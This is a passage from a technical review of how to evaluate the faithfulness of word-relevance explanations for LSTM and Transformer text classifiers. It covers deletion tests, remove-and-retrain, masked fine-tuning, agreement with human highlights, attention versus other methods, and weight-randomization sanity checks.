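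Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make the stronger objection that a deletion test is itself an explanation method, so it measures how similar two methods are, not how faithful either one is. To demonstrate this, they trained BERT, a language model without recurrence, to classify the two-class version of the Stanford sentences. They compared three explanation methods that alter the sentence in different ways. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that BERT considers likely in that position. HEDGE keeps a word or phrase, replaces everything else with a padding symbol and measures the resulting prediction.

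The winner depended on how the test altered the sentences (higher scores are better in every row):

| Alteration used in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method did best on the test that most resembled it. The best method for each test stayed the same when Ju and colleagues summarised the effect of the alterations in another way. They conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods quantitatively.

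That conclusion seems too strong. The third row measures something different from the other two, since it rewards finding words that are enough for the prediction by themselves. In the second row, Marg is only 0.013 better than leave-one-out. The objection also depends on what one wants from a relevance score. If the score is meant to show which words the network's answer would change without, deletion measures exactly that, and using it isn't circular. But deletion is only an imperfect proxy for how the network used the words when all of them were present, because a sentence with words missing may be ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data.

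For the LSTM results, circularity mainly affects the ranking of occlusion, which has a built-in advantage in this test. It can't easily explain why signal-take-all scores 97 and half-half scores −3, because neither rule deletes anything. Signal-take-all divides up the output of a single run on the intact sentence, yet deleting the words it picks does about as much damage as deleting the words occlusion picks. This is evidence that signal-take-all detects something real about the network, although it might miss some of the same things occlusion misses.

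### Evidence stated twice

Redundancy is one such blind spot. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful," occlusion may give all three adjectives low scores because the other two remain when one is removed. A test that deletes only one word would also miss their relevance, even if an explanation had correctly ranked them highest.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of several deletions with a function of four inputs, each present or absent. The function adds 0.7 to its output if x₁ or x₂ is present, and 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. When all four are present, the output is 1, and removing any one of them doesn't change it. Occlusion therefore gives every input a score of zero, which provides no basis for choosing which to delete first.

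However, the result depends heavily on the order of deletion. Deleting x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in turn produces cumulative drops in the output of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, and their average of 0.6 is the best possible. The worst possible average is 0.325, from the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂, where the cumulative drops are 0, 0, 0.3 and 1. Occlusion gives all four words a relevance of zero, so its scores are compatible with both orders.

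Other deletion orders can therefore score higher than occlusion when a test deletes several words. Zhou and Shah searched for a better order using a classifier based on RoBERTa, another language model without recurrence. They tried every word as the first deletion, kept the 100 most promising partial orders, extended each by one word and repeated. They measured the average fall in the prediction as they deleted the words one by one until none were left. The average fall was 0.740 for the search, 0.509 for occlusion and 0.218 for a random order.

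LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the sentence, reached 0.682 without searching for the best order. Converted to the scale that Arras and colleagues used, the scores are 159 for LIME, 179 for the search and, by definition, 100 for occlusion.

The excess would probably be smaller in the LSTM experiment, which stopped after three words, because occlusion does best when few features are removed. When Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, following occlusion's ranking had a larger effect at first than following integrated gradients' ranking, but a smaller one after about 20 deletions. Still, nobody searched for the best deletion order on the LSTM, so it's unclear how far LRP's 97 is from the best possible result.

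Redundancy also makes it hard to compare deletion results across networks. Replacing each "or" in the function with "and" raises the best possible average from 0.6 to 0.925, because the first deletion then removes 0.7. Edin and colleagues found differences of this size in real language models. On one dataset, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model and poor for the second. They propose rescaling each result between the lowest and highest scores that any deletion order can achieve for that model and input. The scale from random deletion to occlusion is a rougher version of the same idea. Arras and colleagues used it to rank methods on one network, and it works for that, but a score of 97 may not mean the same thing on different networks.

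### A conflicting result on another LSTM

Before the 2019 comparison, Ancona and colleagues had published a less favourable result for LRP, which did worse than other methods on their LSTM. The LSTM had 64 units and classified film reviews of up to 500 words as favourable or unfavourable, with 87.3% accuracy. The researchers chose which words to delete at random rather than in order of relevance, using 100 sets of n words per review at each of several values of n. For each set, they added up the words' relevance scores, replaced the words' vectors with zeros and recorded how much the output changed. They then calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output.

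Arras and colleagues replied in 2019 that these results were "not conclusive" for recurrent networks, because Ancona and colleagues had not used a suitable rule for gates. Ancona's version of LRP treated each product of a gate and a signal as an ordinary gradient would. It therefore counted relevance twice, as Gradient×Input does, and the excess can build up over a long review. It also passed relevance through the gates' sigmoids, where scores can become extremely large.

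The reply is convincing, though limited. The three LRP rules that give gates a share of the relevance also did badly in the deletion test, so it is unsurprising that a version that gives gates even more did poorly. Ancona and colleagues themselves noted, citing the 2017 paper, that LRP with an adjusted rule for products had produced interesting results on LSTMs.

But the reply doesn't show that signal-take-all would have passed the correlation test, which is harder in one respect because it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and covers words of every rank. The deletion test uses only the order, and with three deletions, only the extreme end of it. Signal-take-all gives zero relevance to a word that acts only by closing a forget gate, yet setting that word's vector to zero could change the output considerably. A few such words might hardly affect the deletion results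 and still lower the correlation. Neither group reported running signal-take-all through the correlation test on an LSTM.

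## Masking words and retraining the network

The deletion test assumes that any change in the network's output is caused by the loss of the deleted words. But a sentence with missing words is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers have tried to remove this ambiguity by training networks on texts with gaps.

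### Outputs for unfamiliar inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a network's accuracy on images. Their network classified 76.68% of a large set of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

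Gaps can also push the output in a consistent direction. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant parts of a medical scan makes a classifier more likely to predict "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. In a deletion test, the masked parts would wrongly count as evidence for a tumour.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual form of this objection too weak. They argue that there is no doubt about why a single trained network's output changed, because someone replaced some words and this network responds to the replacement in this way. Asking how it would respond if it had been trained on such inputs is, on their account, asking about a different network.

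Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect a relevance score to reflect how the network learned from data to treat a word as evidence, but the network's output on an unfamiliar input depends heavily on other things, such as the random weights training began with. They call explanations based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanations convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

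They give the example of BERT trained to classify single words by sentiment, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain a classification, one replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Since each input is only one word long, the altered input is always the mask token alone. The dictionary doesn't contain that token, so the classifier never learned what sentiment to give it. (BERT does meet the token in its earlier general training, but without a sentiment label.)

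Suppose the classifier gives "decent" a 0.6 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.3, the relevance of "decent" is +0.3. If different starting weights lead it to give the token 0.9, the relevance is −0.3. The prediction for "decent" is the same both times, and nothing in the dictionary explains the change of sign.

The way words are removed also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. With BERT on the two-class Stanford sentences, setting word vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. With RoBERTa, deleting words lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from the network's attention mechanism. Arras and colleagues had tried both zero vectors and deletion on their LSTM, and the choice made little difference.

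Sarpong and Commey prefer realistic replacements from a generative model, though that model then has to be checked too. Hase and colleagues tested a version of this idea that averages over likely words for each gap, as predicted by BERT, and accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best alternative. They interpret low accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but another possible reason is that a likely replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence instead of just removing information, as when "terrible" replaces "great".

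In the LSTM deletion experiments, random deletion also left gaps, so gaps alone can't explain why deleting the words chosen by signal-take-all did so much more damage. The comparison doesn't fully rule out an effect of the gaps, though, because a sentence may differ more from the network's training sentences without its adjective than without "the".

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *F-Fidelity*. They computed integrated gradients for an LSTM trained on the two-class Stanford sentences, then added increasing amounts of noise to the scores. Because more noise makes an explanation worse, they knew the correct ranking. Plain deletion recovered it almost perfectly for the LSTM, but nearly reversed it for an image network with another explanation method. Gaps may therefore matter less for LSTMs on text than for image networks, although telling an explanation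 from a noisy copy is easier than ranking two different methods.

### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They compute relevance scores for every input in the training and test sets and replace the highest-scoring share of each input with an uninformative value. They then train a network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. If the explanation method found the informative features, this network should be less accurate than one trained after random removal.

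They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

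On three photo datasets, the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random removal under ROAR, although both had seemed to work when the network was not retrained. Methods that combined squared gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better than random removal.

However, a result no better than random is hard to interpret, because the method may have chosen uninformative features or the remaining features may contain the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a network relies on "great", a faithful explanation ranks that word first. ROAR then masks "great" and trains a new network, which can learn to use "liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful explanation looks no better than a random one.

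In the plain deletion test, redundancy is a problem only if the network can already use the second word. With retraining, even a word that the original network ignored can hide the importance of one that it used.

### Recomputing relevance after each round

Madsen and colleagues try to solve this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the relevance scores each time it retrains the network:

1. Train the network on whole texts and measure its performance on the test set.
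2. Score every word in the data with the explanation method, using the true class as the target.
3. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of the words in each text with a mask token.
4. Train a new network on the masked texts and measure its performance.
5. Compute new scores with the new network, mask another 10%, and repeat until every word is masked.

In the film example, the network trained without "great" has to rely on "liked". A faithful method should therefore rank "liked" first in the next round, and performance should fall once that word is masked too. Masking words instead of deleting them keeps the text the same length, so a change in length can't affect the result.

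The procedure produces a curve of performance against the share of words masked, which Madsen and colleagues compare with the curve for random masking. At masking share r_i, let p_i be the performance under the method's masking and b_i the performance under random masking. With every word masked, performance is b_I. The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the area between the random curve and b_I:

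score = Σ_i ½·(r_(i+1) − r_i)·[(b_i − p_i) + (b_(i+1) − p_(i+1))] / Σ_i ½·(r_(i+1) − r_i)·[(b_i − b_I) + (b_(i+1) − b_I)]

Suppose performance is 90% on whole texts and 40% on fully masked ones. With half the words masked, it is 70% under random masking and 50% under the method's masking. The score is the area between the two curves (10) divided by the area between the random curve and 40% (27.5), or about 36%. A score of zero means the method did no better than random masking overall, and 100% means performance fell to its minimum as soon as masking began.

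Hooker's artificial data has four informative features that are redundant with one another. When the weights of a linear model served as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible order of removal on this data, and plain ROAR did worse. The difference also appeared in long hospital records with a lot of repeated information, where the gradient beat random masking only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the scores.

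### Scores for an LSTM with attention

The main experiment covered eight datasets and two networks, RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM with attention. The attention layer gives each word a weight, and the network uses the weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs to classify the text. Madsen and colleagues tested these weights as explanations for the LSTM, although researchers dispute whether attention explains anything. They also tested the length of the gradient vector, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients with 50 points. They trained every network with five random seeds.

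SST is the two-class version of the Stanford sentences, and IMDB contains longer film reviews. Diabetes and Anemia use hospital records. In SNLI, the network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The three bAbI tasks ask questions about short artificial stories, with answers that depend on one, two or three sentences. The LSTM's results were as follows, with all scores in per cent:

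| Dataset | Mean length in words | Performance, whole → fully masked | Attention | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 2,267 | 88 → 39 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 2,207 | 81 → 45 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 181 | 90 → 33 | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 16 | 78 → 67 | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 20 | 82 → 33 | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
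| bAbI-1 | 38 | 100 → 15 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 96 | 68 → 16 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 308 | 60 → 20 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

No method is best on every dataset. Integrated gradients has the highest score on both film datasets and the lowest on five of the other six. Madsen and colleagues think it is rarely worth the extra computation. The 95% confidence intervals include zero for the gradient on Anemia and IMDB, for Gradient×Input on Anemia and for integrated gradients on Diabetes, so in those cases the method may be no better than random masking.

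The type of network also matters. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for the LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa. On bAbI-3 the order reversed, with 25.9% for the LSTM and −27.9% for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so a good result on one network may not hold for another.

The SNLI scores need some caution because masking could lower performance by only 11 points. Madsen and colleagues masked only one of the two sentences, and the LSTM still scored 67% with that sentence fully masked because the other sentence is often enough to predict the answer. A score of −13.9% therefore means that the method's masking left performance at most about 1.5 points higher, on average, than random masking did.

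The size of the masking steps can also change the ranking. When Madsen and colleagues masked one word at a time, up to ten words, integrated gradients was the worst method for the LSTM on IMDB, although it has the highest score in the table. Ten words are about 5% of an average IMDB review, so a method can do badly on the first few words and still do well over the whole curve.

Madsen and colleagues didn't test LRP. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute the advantage that signal-take-all had over Gradient×Input in the deletion test.

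### What retraining measures

Retraining gets the network used to masked words, but it also changes the network. The explanations in the first round describe the original network, while performance after masking is measured on the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops more than it does under random removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too. Madsen and colleagues concede that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture rather than one particular trained network. Recursive ROAR also gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single sentence is faithful.

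*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that Hooker's argument can fail. In its example, each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are independently 0 or 1, and the correct label equals x₁. A faithful method marks whichever feature the network relies on. If the network mistakenly relies on x₂, ROAR removes x₂, and the retrained network can still get every label right from x₁.

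A fixed rule that marks x₁ for every network would get a better ROAR score than the faithful method, even though the rule contains no information about any network. This is because the retrained network has no access to x₁ and performs at chance. A method scores well on ROAR when it finds the features that predict the label in the data. These are often the features a good network uses, but if a network has learned to use the wrong ones, a faithful explanation of it scores badly. Recomputing the relevance scores after each round wouldn't prevent this, since the fixed rule would still remove x₁ first.

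Song and colleagues also tested this on real images by blurring the relevance maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons. Blurring tends to produce masks that cover connected areas, and these remove more of an object than scattered pixels do. A similar bias might exist for neighbouring words in a text, but their experiments covered only images.

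Masking can also leak the correct answer. If an explanation method finds that "bad" is strong evidence for a negative review, the test masks "bad" in the negative reviews. The word then remains mostly in positive reviews, such as those containing "not bad", and the retrained network can use it to predict a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. They expect Recursive ROAR to correct some of the leakage in the next round, when a faithful method should mark the remaining "bad" as important.

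Leakage can still distort a ranking if it affects some methods more than others. Zheng and colleagues applied ROAR to the image explanations that plain deletion had ranked in nearly the reverse of the correct order. ROAR also reversed the correct ranking almost completely. They blame leakage and possible problems in retraining. They didn't run ROAR on their text datasets.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe many faithfulness tests in one mathematical form, but leave out ROAR because it changes the network. They also show that three common tests of a fixed network can rank the same two explanations differently for faithfulness, so keeping the network fixed doesn't settle which test to use.

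### Training on masked text from the start

A network that has already learned to handle masked words needs no retraining during the test. In 2021, Hase and colleagues trained BERT this way by adding a masked copy of every text to the training data, with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words left unmasked. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

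Training on masked texts also changed how explanations scored. One test measured how far the network's confidence fell when the words marked by an explanation were removed. On a dataset of yes/no reading questions, removing the words marked by the best explanations from a random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points for the ordinary network and 31.6 points for the one trained on masked texts. Hase and colleagues think an ordinary network's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1 because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to it.

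Retraining could even change the order of two methods. On SNLI, the ordinary network lost 11.9 points of confidence when given only the words chosen by Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that almost guarantees the prediction, and 20.0 points when given only those chosen by LIME. Networks trained on masked texts lost 31.0 points with Anchors and 27.1 with LIME. The reversal could be due to the unfamiliar inputs, but the methods were also explaining different networks, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

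Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the approach to any amount of masking. During fine-tuning, they left half of the texts in each batch unmasked and masked between 0% and 100% of the words in the rest. RoBERTa lost no performance on unmasked texts in any of 16 datasets. They then followed the Recursive ROAR procedure, recomputing relevance after each round of masking, but without retraining the network.

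Random masking in training doesn't guarantee that the network can handle the masks an explanation method chooses, which may remove every emotional word at once. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test to compare the network's internal values for texts masked by explanation methods with its values for randomly masked texts. After masked fine-tuning, almost none of these texts tested as unusual. This doesn't prove that the network handles them properly, because the test can miss problems.

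On the two-class Stanford sentences, the gradient scored 40% with this approach, compared with 26% for RoBERTa under Recursive ROAR. Integrated gradients, with the signs of its scores ignored, scored 45%, compared with 33%. Madsen and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect because the networks differ and Recursive ROAR leaks the label.

Occlusion, which here masks one word at a time, achieved a result of 171% when it kept the signs of its relevance scores. Results can exceed 100% because removing only the words that support the correct class can make the network choose the wrong one, which is worse than having no words at all. Occlusion also has the same built-in advantage here as in the deletion test.

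*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts an explanation as faithful only if the network was trained on the kind of altered input used to test it. If the scores imply that masking a word will lower the output score by 1.2 and it actually falls by 1.0, the error is within a tolerance of 0.2, but the explanation is faithful only if the network was also trained on masked text. The paper's language model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition because it is trained from the start to restore masked words, with the share of masked words varying from none to all.

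By this standard, the deletion results for the sentiment LSTM can't show that any method is faithful. But ignoring them altogether seems too strict, because the unfamiliar gaps left by deleted words are unlikely to explain the large difference between signal-take-all and the other LRP rules.

Training on masked text also helps only if people use the resulting network. Further training of an LSTM already in use produces a different network, and it is again uncertain whether the results apply to the original. Zheng and colleagues accept this compromise. They fine-tune a copy on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate explanations of the original. For their LSTM on the Stanford sentences, this method ranked the noisy explanations no better than plain deletion had.

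## Comparing relevance with human highlights and with other scores

Deletion and retraining both use altered texts. Other tests leave the text intact and compare its relevance scores with an outside reference, such as the words people highlighted or the scores of a second method. These tests are easy to run, but a match is informative only if the reference is related to how the network works.

### Five properties on three text tasks

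In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used three datasets in which people had highlighted the words that justify the correct label. The first, e-SNLI, adds highlights to SNLI's sentence pairs. The second contains film reviews averaging 835 words, and the third contains tweets labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT (a Transformer), with five random seeds each.

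The study tested the gradient, Gradient×Input, occlusion, LIME, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at ReLUs) and Shapley value sampling (which estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of words). It did not test LRP, integrated gradients or contextual decomposition, so it can't show whether the signal-take-all rule keeps its advantage on these tasks.

They measured five properties:

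- Human agreement: how highly the method ranks the highlighted words.
- Faithfulness: how quickly performance falls as they mask words in order of relevance, in steps of 10% and without retraining. The score is the area under the performance curve, so lower is better.
- Confidence indication: how accurately a simple model can predict the network's confidence from the gap between the relevance scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes. The score is the mean error.
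- Rationale consistency: whether two networks with similar internal activations on a text also get similar relevance scores for it. The pairs include untrained networks.
- Dataset consistency: the same comparison for two texts and one network.

Average precision measures how well a method's ranking of words agrees with human highlights. Suppose people highlighted two words in a sentence and the method ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first word and 2/4 at the fourth, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Random word scores give a higher average precision when people highlight more words. The result is 0.573 on the tweets, where people highlighted about half the words, but only 0.079 on the film reviews, where they highlighted about 7%.

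The results for the LSTM on e-SNLI were:

| Method | Human agreement (higher is better) | Area under masking curve (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) | Rationale consistency (higher is better) | Dataset consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.502 | 38.3 | 0.163 | 0.662 | 0.160 |
| Gradient×Input, length | 0.511 | 38.0 | 0.163 | 0.664 | 0.183 |
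| Gradient×Input, mean | 0.364 | 49.5 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.142 |
| Occlusion | 0.358 | 54.7 | 0.147 | 0.697 | 0.363 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.396 | 51.1 | 0.118 | 0.657 | 0.398 |
| LIME | 0.429 | 51.9 | 0.127 | 0.700 | 0.415 |

"Length" and "mean" are two ways to combine the values for a word's vector into one score. The mean version of Gradient×Input ranks words the same way as the usual sum, while the length version discards the signs. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the mean does worse because it smooths out differences between words. But for the plain gradient, the mean and the length gave almost identical results, so the treatment of signs may matter more than smoothing.

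No method is best on every property. Shapley value sampling, LIME and occlusion predict confidence best, unsurprisingly, since they are computed from changes in the network's output. For rationale consistency, occlusion is the best method for the LSTM on all three tasks according to the paper's text, but the detailed results support this only for the film reviews. LIME does slightly better than occlusion on e-SNLI, and the gradient does much better on the tweets.

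The faithfulness column conflicts with the deletion test on the sentiment LSTM, where occlusion set the top of the scale and the squared gradient scored only 35. Here the gradient's length, which ranks words identically to the squared gradient, is close to the best and occlusion is the worst. The tasks differ, and this test masks words until none are left, which reduces occlusion's built-in advantage, but it's still hard to see why occlusion should come last.

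### What agreement with people measures

Atanasova and colleagues found that a network that scores well on faithfulness need not score well on human agreement. With the length version of Gradient×Input on e-SNLI, BERT and the LSTM had similar masking scores (37.1 and 38.0), but human agreement was 0.624 for BERT and 0.511 for the LSTM. The convolutional network had the best (lowest) masking score, 31.6, but its human agreement was 0.580, below BERT's.

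Even on the same network, methods that agree about equally well with human highlights can also have different masking scores. For the LSTM on tweets, occlusion and the length version of Gradient×Input agreed with people almost equally well (0.694 and 0.697), but their masking scores were 48.7 and 36.8.

Agreement between relevance and human highlights depends on both the network and the explanation method, so low agreement doesn't show which of them caused the mismatch. Comparisons with the hand-marked newsgroup posts in the "Kolstad" example have the same limitation.

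The most worrying results come from untrained LSTMs with random weights. On e-SNLI, the length of the gradient scored 0.410 for agreement with human highlights in these networks, compared with 0.502 in the trained ones and 0.297 for random scores. More than half of the improvement over chance therefore didn't require any training. On the film reviews, the untrained networks scored 0.106 and the trained ones 0.108, though the trained LSTM was also poor at classifying these reviews. One possible reason is that an untrained LSTM responds most to words in certain positions, and people may happen to highlight words there.

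### The weights of a word-counting model

A reference can also come from a simpler model. Logistic regression on word counts gives each word one fixed weight that can be read directly from the model. Murdoch and colleagues trained such a model alongside their LSTM and calculated the correlation between its weights and the LSTM's word scores. They argued that people generally treat these weights as a gold standard when the logistic regression is accurate enough.

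They also ran a test with longer phrases, using reviews in the Stanford data that contained a phrase with the opposite sentiment to the whole review, such as a long compliment in a negative review. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones.

| Method | Correlation with word weights, Stanford | Correlation with word weights, Yelp | Separation of phrases, Stanford |
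|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Cell decomposition is an earlier method that splits the LSTM's output into a sum of word scores. Contextual decomposition ranks first in both Stanford columns, but the order of the other methods depends heavily on the reference. Integrated gradients falls from second on word weights to fourth on phrases, while Gradient×Input rises from last to second.

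Arras and colleagues object that a word-counting model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. They have the same concern about phrase labels, which people assigned without considering the rest of the sentence. In "used to be my favorite", an example from Murdoch and colleagues, "favorite" has a strongly positive weight in the word-counting model, and only contextual decomposition gives it a positive score in the LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a success. But an LSTM might well learn to treat "favorite" as negative after "used to be", and a faithful score would then be negative.

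Contextual decomposition also has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with faithfulness. Its scores for single words leave out interactions, so they should resemble the scores of a model without interactions.

The comparison is still useful as a rough check. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the Stanford reviews correctly and the word-counting model 83.2%, so the two probably rely on much of the same evidence. A correlation near zero would be a reason to distrust a method, but the difference between 0.724 and 0.758 doesn't justify preferring the method with the higher correlation.

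### Attention compared with other methods

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used other explanation methods as the reference. They tested whether an LSTM's attention weights rank words in the same order as the gradient and leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

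The average τ between attention and the gradient was about 0.39 on the Stanford sentences, 0.37 on IMDB and 0.17 on bAbI-2. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.69 on the Stanford sentences. They suspect that the LSTM lowers τ because its output at each word also contains information about other words. A high attention weight at "waste" may therefore reflect earlier words.

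*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that such correlations are often misleading because the order of the unimportant words adds noise. Jain and Wallace had already pointed out that noise should also lower the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher. But noise may affect attention more, since Madsen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on fewer words than the other methods do.

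Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative film review, the network gave most attention to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found other weights that focused on "was" and gave the same prediction. They argue that it is therefore misleading to present "waste" as the reason.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject this second argument. The layer that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network and might never produce the alternative weights. Alternatives are also easy to find when an average review has 179 weights and only one output number has to stay the same. Besides, the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

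Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. On IMDB, one such network performed as well as the original, although the distance between their attention weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. An LSTM's attention weights can therefore change a lot without affecting its performance, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found this harder to achieve than changing the weights separately for each review.

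They then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the network trained to differ. They conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. However, this test shows only that the weights are useful for the task and doesn't show that the LSTM used the words in that way, a weakness it shares with remove-and-retrain.

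### Why agreement between methods proves so little

The correlation results, which both sides accept, don't settle whether attention is faithful. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth. Madsen and colleagues argue that a correlation with another method, or the lack of one, is informative about faithfulness only if someone has verified that method.

Two methods can agree because they miss the same effect, as LRP with signal-take-all and contextual decomposition do when a word only closes a forget gate. They can also agree because they do the same calculation, as LRP and Gradient×Input do in a ReLU network. Agreement would be better evidence if the methods made independent errors, but many use the same gradients or the same zero vectors.

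Disagreement between two methods is just as hard to interpret. One of them may be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which, or they may measure different things. On bAbI-2, attention and the gradient had a τ of only 0.17, yet both did well on a similar LSTM under Recursive ROAR.

### Randomizing the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed comparing explanations with a reference that is known to be wrong. They computed an explanation for a trained image classifier, replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and computed the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. They randomized the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and also randomized each layer on its own. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its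 explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient changed substantially, but guided backpropagation barely changed even when all the weights were random. Its images resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using any network. For integrated gradients and Gradient×Input, the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The absolute values of the scores stayed similar, because multiplying an image by random gradients still leaves the shape of the image visible.

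Adebayo and colleagues present the check as a way to reject methods. Passing it shows only that the scores depend on the weights, not that they are useful. For example, a program could add up a network's weights, seed a random number generator with the total, and give each word the next random number. Its scores would change completely with new weights, but they would not measure how relevant each word is.

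Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show mathematically that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on a common version of the randomization check. This gives noisier explanations an advantage, so they warn against using the check to rank methods. In their experiments on images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the check but clearly better on tests that hid parts of the image. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on LRP.

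A failed check can also be misleading. If only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the input, and a faithful explanation should still give those parts low scores. The result also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure is therefore most convincing when all the weights are random and the input contains both parts that a trained network should use and parts that it should ignore.

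## Mixed documents and subject–verb agreement

Human highlights take time to collect and may not match what the network used. Poerner and colleagues therefore built two tests that need no annotators. In each, they assumed where the evidence for the network's prediction should lie and checked whether the word with the highest relevance was there.

Researchers call this kind of test a pointing game. It comes from computer vision, where *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) used one on a large scale to test heatmaps of images. A method scores a hit if the word it marks as most relevant lies in the expected place, and its accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of texts. The rest of the heatmap doesn't count, so a method that puts nearly all the relevance on the right word gets the same score as one that spreads it over the whole text with a slight peak in the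 right place.

### Ten sentences from different documents

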